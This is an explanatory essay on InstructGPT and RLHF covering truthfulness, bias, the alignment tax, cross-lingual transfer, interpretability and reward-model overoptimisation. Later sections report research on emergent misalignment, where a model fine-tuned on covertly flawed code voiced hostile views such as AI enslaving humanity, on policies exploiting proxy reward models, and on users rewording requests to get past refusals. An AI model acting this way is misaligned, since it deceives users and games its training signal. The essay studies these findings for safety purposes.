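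The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret, partly because Ouyang and colleagues described them differently in different parts of the paper. In the introduction to their March 2022 preprint, they wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", but in the results section they reported "small but significant improvements" in human ratings. For the NeurIPS version later that year, they kept the wording of the results section, changed the introduction to "more often than GPT-3", and removed a sentence saying that the results were equally strong when questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong were left out.

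The likely source of "twice" is an automatic scorer that came with the benchmark. Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to predict whether a person would rate an answer true, and another to predict whether a person would find it informative. According to these scorers, the largest InstructGPT model gave answers that were both true and informative between 1.3 and 2.7 times as often as GPT-3, depending on the prompt:

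| Prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Six example questions with answers | 25% | 69% |
| An instruction to answer carefully and avoid myths | 23% | 49% |
| Both | 24% | 32% |

In February 2022 the benchmark's creators, Evans, Lin and Hilton, had people rate a random sample of InstructGPT's answers, and these ratings were lower than the automatic scores. The automatic scorers had been about 90% accurate at predicting human truthfulness ratings for families of models they had not trained on, but InstructGPT wrote in a new style. Its answers were long and nearly always mentioned something concrete, which made them look informative. They were also full of caveats, which had tended to appear with true answers in the scorers' training data.

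A caveat can itself be false, however. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated a reply that the result could not be predicted accurately because it depended so much on factors such as the size and density of the ball and the material of the pumpkin. Evans and colleagues counted answers of this form as false when the listed factors did not really explain why the question was hard. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused this tendency to hedge by asking labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

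The final paper thanks Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains, which are best described as "small but significant". Like the reward model, the scorers were language models trained on human judgements, and they overrated a kind of answer unlike those in their training data.

Evans and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, on which InstructGPT improved slowly with size. If the trend had continued in a straight line, a model with a billion times as many parameters as GPT-3 would have scored only 48%, about half the estimated human score. They thought progress would probably be faster, and the trend was based on only three data points. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, later replaced the multiple-choice version because a potential flaw could inflate models' scores.

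### Toxicity and bias

OpenAI tested toxicity by asking the models to continue the beginnings of sentences, some of them offensive. With an instruction to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without the instruction there was no difference, and with an instruction to be offensive InstructGPT was considerably more toxic. Its advantage therefore came from following the instruction to be polite, and there was no sign of a general tendency to avoid toxic language.

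The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. In one pair, a mechanic phones a customer to say that "he" or "she" has finished the repair. The score is the entropy of the model's choice between the two sentences, which is 1 if both get the same probability and 0 if one gets all the probability.

| Test | Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender (gender and occupation) | None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
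| Winogender | Be respectful | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| CrowS-Pairs (several kinds of stereotype) | None | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Be respectful | 0.36 | 0.24 |

InstructGPT's choices were about as lopsided as GPT-3's when the prompt included no instruction, and more lopsided when it included a request to be respectful. By this measure InstructGPT was then more biased, but the measure is crude, because a model that firmly preferred the less stereotyped sentence every time would also score close to 0. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern, and thought that models given instructions might be more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotyped.

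### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when it is trained to do what people want. If the loss is large, developers have a reason not to align their models.

The next table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, first with only an instruction in the prompt and then with worked examples added. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some reasoning with numbers, such as finding the second-largest age group in a passage of census figures. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short description, and its scores are percentages correct. The other scores measure overlap with reference answers or translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

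| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning without the pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Instruction | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | With examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Instruction | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | With examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | Instruction | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | With examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
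| HellaSwag | Instruction | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | With examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without the pretraining term, scores fell sharply, by up to half on DROP. Adding the term recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score. It helped very little on DROP when the prompt had only an instruction. In that setting, the supervised fine-tuned model had already fallen to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the loss.

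Some of InstructGPT's loss on DROP may come from the form of its answers rather than from weaker reading ability. The score compares the words in an answer with those in a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses marks. With worked examples, which show the model what form to use, the shortfall shrank from 12 points to 2.

Mixing in ordinary text to repair the benchmark scores roughly doubled the training time. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not work as well. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, multiplying the usual penalty by 100 still left the scores below their original level and badly reduced the reward. When OpenAI trained this small model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

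*Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that some customers found InstructGPT "significantly less creative" than the base models, which OpenAI had not realised from running public benchmarks. Nearly half of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing, so this could have mattered more to them than a few points on a reading test.

### Was feedback worth a hundredfold increase in size?

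Labellers preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, about 135 times as many. They did so even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

The training was cheap, too. OpenAI measured it in petaflop/s-days, where one is the work done in a day by a machine running at a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of these. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60:

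$$\frac{60}{3640} \approx 0.016$$

Reinforcement learning took about 1.6% as much compute as training GPT-3, and supervised fine-tuning of a model the same size took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13%. These figures leave out experimental runs and people's time. OpenAI estimated that the human feedback took about 20,000 hours, which is 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, for each of 40 labellers.

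Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback did more to make models helpful to users than "a 100x model size increase". They inferred that spending more on alignment was, at that time, more cost-effective than training larger models. The preprint adds the condition "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution", but the conference version draws the same conclusion without it. An undated researcher's note, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, goes further and recommends the work even to people interested only in capabilities, "given the equal performance with ~100x fewer parameters".

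OpenAI's own benchmark results show that "equal performance" is wrong. These are the scores with only an instruction in the prompt. SST is the film-review task, scored as a percentage correct. QuAC tests question answering in a conversation about a passage and is scored in the same way as SQuAD.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
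| SQuAD | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| DROP | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| French to English | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |
| QuAC | 32.1 | 35.0 | 42.6 |
| SST | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 |

The large GPT-3 beat the small InstructGPT on all six of these tests and on two others, with or without worked examples. Only on summarisation did the small model score higher, by a narrow margin in overlap with reference summaries. (The published scores for two different summarisation datasets are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.)

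On most of these tests, the small InstructGPT performed like the small model it started from. On SQuAD, DROP and translation, it scored further below the large GPT-3 than the starting model had. On the film-review task, however, it made up about 70% of the difference. That task needs little knowledge, and a model can fail it just by not doing what the prompt asks.

Truthfulness did not improve at this size either. In human ratings on TruthfulQA, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, the only InstructGPT model to do so. This was also the model whose answers labellers preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The labellers were supposed to put truthfulness first, but they could judge it only by what they knew or could check.

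The choice of measure also makes the hundredfold figure look large. Ouyang and colleagues observed at the outset that making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at following a user's intent. A large base model continues a list of exercises more fluently than a small one, but neither continuation is much help to a user who wanted an answer. If size adds little to the score, anything that raises the score will look equivalent to an enormous increase in size. On translation, where size helps a great deal, the same training would appear to make the small model worse.

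The comparison showed only that a small model with feedback could beat a large one without it. OpenAI had no model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 to test, so the experiment gives no reason to think that feedback improved the 175-billion-parameter model as much as scaling it to 17.5 trillion parameters would have. Size still mattered after feedback, since the largest InstructGPT model did better than the small one on nearly all of the benchmarks.

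OpenAI's original, narrower claim holds up much better. Because the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, they were better suited to testing usefulness to OpenAI's customers than general ability. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 even on prompts written for GPT-3, and also when new labellers judged the answers. By August 2022 OpenAI could also report that its customers, on average, preferred InstructGPT to the base models. This was strong evidence that a company should spend its next million dollars on labellers rather than on a bigger model, at least while its customers mostly wanted short pieces of writing that an ordinary reader could judge.

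## Where instruction following carried over and where it did not

InstructGPT's high preference scores came from requests much like those in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the largest model on instructions that its fine-tuning had barely covered, in languages other than English or about code, and it followed many of them. This mattered to them because people can't supervise a model on every task, so human feedback would be much more useful if its effects spread to tasks that no labeller had checked.

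### A frog, a list and replies in English

Most of the published evidence consists of two examples. One is the French request for a story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 had responded with more story assignments, but InstructGPT wrote a story in French about a lost frog that jumps into a time machine and arrives in an ancient city.

The other prompt contained a short program that calculates a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose r things from n, and asked what the program's list C was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as though the question came from an exam paper. InstructGPT replied that the list stores values of the binomial coefficient while the function runs. Ouyang and colleagues noted that this answer isn't quite right. The list holds part of one row of Pascal's triangle, each pass through the loop turns it into the next row, and the function returns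 a single entry.

InstructGPT was less dependable about which language to use. It often replied in English to instructions in other languages, so when given an instruction in French, it sometimes did the right task but answered in English.

Ouyang and colleagues hand-picked these prompts, though not the model's answers to them, and kept no count, so the examples can't show how often any of this happened. Even without worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 answered the question about the list roughly half the time, and with more careful prompting it could do tasks of both kinds. The training had therefore made the model more likely to do something it could already do. The examples compare GPT-3 only with the finished InstructGPT, so they don't show whether the labellers' example answers or the reinforcement learning made the difference.

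The training data also included some prompts in other languages. OpenAI's three datasets held about 110,000 prompts. If between 96% and 99% were in English, then about 1,100 to 4,400 were in other languages, of which there were more than 20, including French, Swahili and Tibetan. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge, but labellers sometimes used a translation service to check simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. The model had probably received a little direct feedback on French. Schulman made a stronger claim on Talk RL, that the model would often do a decent job in a fairly rare language with no instruction data at all, but he gave no figures.

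### Leike's puzzle

More than a year later, Jan Leike, who led the InstructGPT team with Ryan Lowe, still could not explain why this had worked. In July 2023 he told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the model was really good at following instructions in other languages although its fine-tuning data was almost all English, and "we don't know why". Someone could ask in German for a summary and get a correct one in English. Leike pointed out that although the model understood German, it would not necessarily follow German instructions. It could have learned to follow English instructions and do something else with German ones.

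Schulman's explanation, carry-over from pretraining, accounts for half of this. GPT-3 had been trained on plenty of French and German text, so InstructGPT did not need to learn either language from its labellers. But before fine-tuning, the model tended to continue a German request with more text of the same sort. Carry-over does not explain why fine-tuning on English examples changed that tendency too.

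Shared internal representations would explain why instruction following carried over between languages. Suppose the model converts a request for a summary into much the same internal pattern whether the request is in English or German, and uses language-specific machinery only to read the request and write the answer. Training that changes what the model does with that pattern would then affect both languages. There was already some evidence for such patterns. Lample and colleagues had shown in 2018 that a computer could learn to translate without any paired sentences, by lining up the representations it had learned separately from text in each language. But the explanation also requires fine-tuning to act mainly on the shared part of the model, which was a guess in 2023.

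Another possible explanation is that learning favours simple rules. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions if they are in English" and fits the training data equally well, so the model should learn the general rule. Its success in German would then need no more explanation than its success on a new English prompt.

The English replies don't fit this argument very well. Nearly every training example paired an English request with an English answer, so the data were consistent both with replying in the user's language and with always replying in English. The model sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. It is easier to call the intended rule natural after seeing the results than to predict which rules will be natural for a network.

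People who had watched other skills carry over between languages had good grounds to expect instruction following to do the same, and Leike himself said the effect had turned up in other settings. But that did not explain the effect, and he wanted to know the mechanism inside the model. Nobody knew how language models counted or answered physics questions either, so this gap in understanding may not have been special, but it looked like one of the easier ones to close, because an experimenter can hold the request fixed and change only the language. It also bore on the practical question of how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, which Leike's team was by then studying.

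### Counting what carries over

OpenAI had only given examples of this carry-over, but by 2024 researchers were measuring it. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2, a base model pretrained mostly on English text, using only English instructions. They then gave it the same 30 instructions in English, French, Portuguese and Russian, and colleagues who were native or fluent speakers scored the answers from 0 to 2. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter version, trained on either 15,000 examples from a collection called Dolly or 1,000 from a more carefully selected one called LIMA.

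| Score out of 2 | Dolly: English | Dolly: other languages | LIMA: English | LIMA: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Reply in the right language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 1.16 |

With 15,000 examples, instruction following carried over well, though with some loss of quality. The model occasionally made up Russian words and padded some answers with obvious advice, such as to install a window blind by following the instructions that came with it. More seriously, its tendency to answer carried over more completely than the knowledge it needed to answer correctly. When asked for the rules of games popular in the United States, it explained them well in English but often invented them in the other languages.

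The LIMA results show that tests in English can easily miss failures of transfer to other languages. The two models scored about the same in English, but in the other languages the one trained on 1,000 examples often replied in the wrong language or wrote incoherent text. Too high a learning rate, which makes each update change the model too much, also led to replies in the wrong language or in a mixture of languages. Chirkova and Nikoulina describe both problems as overfitting to English. InstructGPT may have overfitted in a similar way, since Ouyang and colleagues trained it on the same 13,000 or so example answers 16 times. That would fit its frequent English replies, but it is only a guess.

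A base model pretrained on more languages was better at choosing which language to answer in. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, used PaLM 2, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They translated 4,640 English examples into 11 other languages and fine-tuned 12 copies of the model, one per language. For each test language, a larger PaLM 2 model compared every copy's answers with those of the copy trained in that language, giving 1 point for a win, half for a tie and none for a loss. A score of 50% means that training in another language worked as well as training in the test language.

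Every copy could follow instructions to some extent in every language. The copy trained in Hindi was the weakest on average, but it still scored over 30% in nine of the other 11 languages. Training in English, Italian or Spanish carried over best. All the copies consistently answered in the language of the instruction, whatever language they had been trained in. Shaham and colleagues attributed this to PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining.

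Shaham and colleagues next replaced 40 of the English training examples, about 1% of the total, with examples divided among the 11 other languages. Scores in those languages rose sharply. When they repeated this with only five other languages, scores also improved in six languages that the fine-tuning had not included. InstructGPT's data was between 1% and 4% non-English. OpenAI could reasonably call that almost exclusively English, but this result suggests that the small non-English share may explain much of InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in other languages.

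They found no strong link between how similar two languages were and how well training in one helped the other. English and Korean, for instance, are unrelated and use different scripts. In *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained multilingual models on dozens of datasets in one of these languages and tested them in the other, on kinds of task left out of the training. Performance improved in both directions, so the effect doesn't depend on starting from English. When the instructions in training and testing were worded the same way, the models did about as well as models trained in the test language, and sometimes better.

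Most of the languages in these studies had plenty of text online. *MaXIFE* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, followed instructions about equally well in English and in French or Italian, but its score for tasks in Kyrgyz nearly doubled when the instructions were in English. Instruction training carried over less to languages the model had learned little of in pretraining.

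All three 2024 studies used supervised fine-tuning, which shows that transfer doesn't require reinforcement learning. More recent work has tested whether gains from reinforcement learning also transfer. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models in 11 languages, one at a time, using a method related to PPO that compares several answers to the same question. Training in French raised scores on French tasks by 25.6 points, and training in Spanish raised those same scores by one point less. Gains carried over less well to Swahili and Telugu, and English was often not the best language to train in. The results of *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) are less encouraging for training in English alone. They varied with the starting model, and adding a second language to the 1,000 training problems helped more than adding any further language.

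### Looking for the shared part

These measurements show that instruction following spreads between languages, but not how. Interpretability researchers look for an explanation in the model's internal activity. They often study features, which are recurring patterns of activity that tend to appear when the text involves one recognisable thing, such as a concept, a grammatical role or a language.

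In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its series of interpretability papers. The researchers had the model complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Its answers depended mainly on three groups of features, which represented the idea of an opposite, the idea of smallness and the language of the text. The first two groups were largely the same in all three languages.

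The researchers then altered each group of features in turn. When they suppressed the "opposite" features and inserted "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" ones, also from English, it produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Swapping the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Because these are interventions, they are better evidence than a finding that the same features are active. However, the synonym features had to be about four times their normal strength before the answer changed.

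In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more general. The shared features for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese ones, and the researchers concluded that English was the "default output". If GPT-3 was organised in a similar way, that would help explain the odd behaviour in Leike's example. Fine-tuning could have changed how the model handled a request for a summary, in the part that all languages share, while a separate mechanism chose the language of the answer. That mechanism would already have favoured English, and training on thousands of English answers would have strengthened the bias. GPT-3 is a much older model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, though, and its default may have worked differently.

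One worry about a single commercial model is that the sharing might only reflect a training set dominated by English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models of their own on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up anything from 90% to 20% of the text. They measured how evenly each feature was spread over the five languages:

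$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s appearances that fall in language $l$. Dividing by $\log 5$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. A feature that appears only in French text scores 0, one that appears equally in French and German scores 0.43, and one that appears equally in all five languages scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The pattern was the same whatever the share of English, and it also appeared in a model trained with no English. It did not appear in models with only four layers, so a network may need a certain depth to develop it.

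Harrasse and colleagues also looked into why models do worse outside English despite this sharing. Part of the reason was that the models often broke Arabic words into small fragments, so the early layers were used to put the words back together. The features that turn a shared idea into words of a particular language were also weaker for languages other than English. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) likewise found features tied to single languages, and showed that activating one can push a model's output towards that language.

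Grammar gives a stricter test of what models share across languages, because languages differ in what they require of a speaker. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how five families of models match a verb's ending to its subject in 29 languages. They ran two prompts that differed only in the subject, for example "I" and "she". They then copied the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, from the "she" run into the "I" run. They measured how far this moved the model towards the ending that goes with "she". Repeating this for every head showed which heads mattered in each language.

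The maps were similar among languages that change their verb endings, and much less like those of languages such as Chinese, which do not. English was in between, resembling the first group mainly in the third person singular, the only present-tense form in which most English verbs change their ending.

This work gives good support to one half of the shared-representation explanation. Models develop internal mechanisms that serve several languages, and Harrasse and colleagues' models developed them from pretraining alone, as Schulman's account would suggest. There is much less evidence for the other half, that fine-tuning on instructions acts mainly on those mechanisms. The experiments concern opposites and verb endings, and neither involves a decision to carry out a request. The sharing is also incomplete, since Chirkova and Nikoulina's model gave the correct rules of a game in English but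 made them up in Russian.

### Socks, pumpkins and films set in France

InstructGPT also made mistakes that a person who could follow instructions this well would rarely make. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated an answer that offered many theories without disputing that people should eat socks. The answer included the claim that some experts believed eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It ended with the statements that there was no hard scientific evidence for any of this and that everyone must decide for themselves why eating socks was important to them.

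Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts contained a false assumption. Labellers had mostly seen sensible questions, where the best response is to accept the premise and answer. The model had learned to do that, and kept doing so when the question made no sense. GPT-3 did not cite experts, but its answer was no better, which was that to eat socks is to taste "the essence of enlightenment".

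Hedging, by contrast, spread too far. Labellers had rewarded humility, and InstructGPT learned to phrase its answers cautiously without learning where caution was needed. It hedged even when asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, which has a fairly obvious answer. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it both hedged and accepted a false premise, treating the reasons for eating socks as uncertain but never questioning whether people should eat them.

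InstructGPT also had trouble with instructions that set several conditions. Ouyang and colleagues' example is a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It could also fail to write a summary with an exact number of sentences. The difficulty more likely came from the tasks themselves than from lack of practice, since about 26% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained explicit constraints, and InstructGPT kept to such limits more often than GPT-3 did. To list the films, the model has to recall titles, dates and settings together while writing one token at a time, without being able to go back and check. Chirkova and Nikoulina's model had similar difficulty two years later. Outside English, it met an added condition in about 65% of cases and almost never capitalised the first letter of every word when asked to.

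So failures that look alike may need different remedies. Ouyang and colleagues thought they could greatly reduce the sock and pumpkin errors by having people search for prompts that caused them and adding those prompts to the training data. A more capable model would probably help more with the film errors.

InstructGPT had learned to do what it was asked, and this carried over to requests its makers would rather it had refused, such as requests for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues thought this obedience was perhaps the model's greatest limitation, but it was not a failure to generalise. OpenAI had put helpfulness first in training and had chosen to let the model comply with harmful requests for the time being. It was hard to decide which requests the model should refuse, because the harm depends on how the text is used. A company might want toxic sentences to train a filter that detects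 them.

### Refusals did not spread as far

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, unlike InstructGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with crimes. Leike told Filan that instruction following had carried over to languages that were rare in the fine-tuning data, but that refusals often did not carry over to the same request in different words, and ChatGPT would then help. "I don't fundamentally know an answer to this question," he said of the difference, and he doubted that anyone did.

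Part of the contrast may come from how people searched for examples. Ouyang and colleagues looked for successes in French and code and published some, while a great many users looked for ways to get round ChatGPT's refusals. One good story about a frog is enough to demonstrate success, but a refusal has to work for every wording that someone tries. If as many people had tried as hard to find French instructions that InstructGPT would not follow, its record in French would have looked worse.

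There are also reasons to expect a real difference. A translated request keeps its meaning, so a model whose features for meaning are shared across languages will treat it much like the original. To refuse a request, a model has to detect what the answer would be used for, and rewording can hide that. Instruction following also competes with refusal, because a reworded harmful request is still an instruction, and the model was trained far more on following instructions than on refusing them. By this reasoning, refusals generalised less well partly because instruction following generalised so widely. No experiment mentioned so far would separate these explanations, and they could all be true.

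### When narrow training spreads too far

In Leike's example of refusals, training affected too few cases, but in 2025 researchers found that it could also affect too many. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on 6,000 examples of a single bad habit. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

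The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways that nobody had trained it to be. These answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

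Control experiments narrow down the cause. One copy of the model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user explained that the code was for a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned. The assistant's half of the conversation was essentially unchanged, so the insecure code alone could not have been enough to produce the effect. The effect depended on whether the code implied that the assistant was helping a teacher or deceiving a customer. The misaligned model also still refused harmful requests much more often than a copy trained to accept them, so its misalignment was not simply a loss of refusals.

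In a follow-up the same year, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They compared the features inside GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning. Several features that had become more active seemed to correspond to kinds of character. The most influential one responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious people in ordinary pretraining text. Strengthening it in the original model made the answers malicious, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved that model's answers. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the misalignment.

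These results fit the idea that behaviour carries over from pretraining. The six thousand pieces of faulty code contained no opinions about humanity, so the hostile views must have come from the pretraining data. Schulman had described something similar on Talk RL. He said that fine-tuning at least narrows the range of internet writers a base model can imitate towards the style its trainers think best, which he expected to be safe and "a bit corporate" in OpenAI's case. Training on deceptive code also seems to narrow the range, but towards writers with hostile views.

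The results count more heavily against the argument from natural concepts. A model's tendency to learn the broad rule behind its examples helps only when that rule is the one its trainers intended. OpenAI wanted its model to follow instructions in every language, and training in English produced that. A model fine-tuned on flawed code learns "write flawed code", but it may also learn "be malicious". Both rules fit the examples, and before the experiment few people would have picked the second as the natural one.

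The persona study also comes closer to the kind of explanation Leike had asked for than the work on languages does, because it identified a feature, showed that fine-tuning had changed it, and showed that directly changing the feature altered the behaviour. An equivalent study of his own puzzle would find the features that mark a passage as a request, check that they respond to German as well as English, and show that fine-tuning in English had changed what the model does when they are active.

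## What happened when models were pushed hard against the reward model

The reward model has to generalise too. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on human rankings, then used it to score new answers that no person checked. Any model can make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. A chatbot's users mostly come across such mistakes by accident, but reinforcement learning in effect searches for the reward model's mistakes, because training makes the policy produce more of any kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

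Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly, but scores the remaining one, a bad answer, above all the good ones. Someone who reads a single random answer will almost never see the mistake. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 generates 1,000 answers and returns the one with the highest score, so it returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the 1,000 is of this kind. The chance of that is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

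### True quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as it is optimised further against a reward model. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and defined true quality as its score. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

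The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in true quality over the starting model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and on the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how soon the reward model's errors take over. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.)

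The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the first formula is easy to work through. The table uses invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.84 |

Quality peaks near best-of-12 and falls back to its starting level by best-of-1,400. Choosing among 64 answers gives a slightly worse result than choosing among four, and requires generating 16 times as many answers. With a better reward model, the peak comes later. If $\beta$ were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the peak would move to about best-of-1,400, and the gain there would be twice the gain at the original peak.

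Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to best-of-1,000, then tested its predictions up to best-of-60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning describes a slower decline. Best-of-n loses all its gains at twice the distance from the starting model at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. But the distances themselves aren't comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

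Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to optimisation producing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores are no longer a good guide. Random error in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with the same spread, half of any gain in the score would be real on average, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall.

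With larger reward models, true quality was higher and peaked later. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a much better result, whereas training on the same ones four times made no difference. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less. To the researchers' surprise, it did not overoptimise any sooner.

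Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the training allows. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained at least 97% of the variation in their results. It implies that extra comparisons bring slow progress. Taken at face value, and with $K$ large enough not to matter, going from 33,000 comparisons to 3.3 million would raise the gain by only about 20%.

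The gold-model experiments probably understate how severe over-optimisation is with human labellers. Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies on the same GPT-3 design, so a proxy may match its gold model more closely than it would match people. The experiments also left out labellers' mistakes, because the gold model was right by definition.

### Anthropic's straight line

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a related pattern six months earlier, in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For much of training, the reward rose roughly linearly with $d$. They suggested that, near the starting point, doubling a change to the policy doubles its effect on the reward but quadruples the KL divergence, so the reward grows with the square root of the divergence.

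However, this reward was the reward model's own score, and Gao and colleagues saw their proxies' scores climb in much the same steady way while true quality fell. To look for overoptimisation, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. The test can miss errors that both reward models share, and shared errors are likely when the same kind of people supply both halves of the data.

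One of Anthropic's early policies often recommended therapy or professional help when a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A stock reply was enough to score well on sensitive questions, and the policy had learned to give one elsewhere too.

### Longer answers

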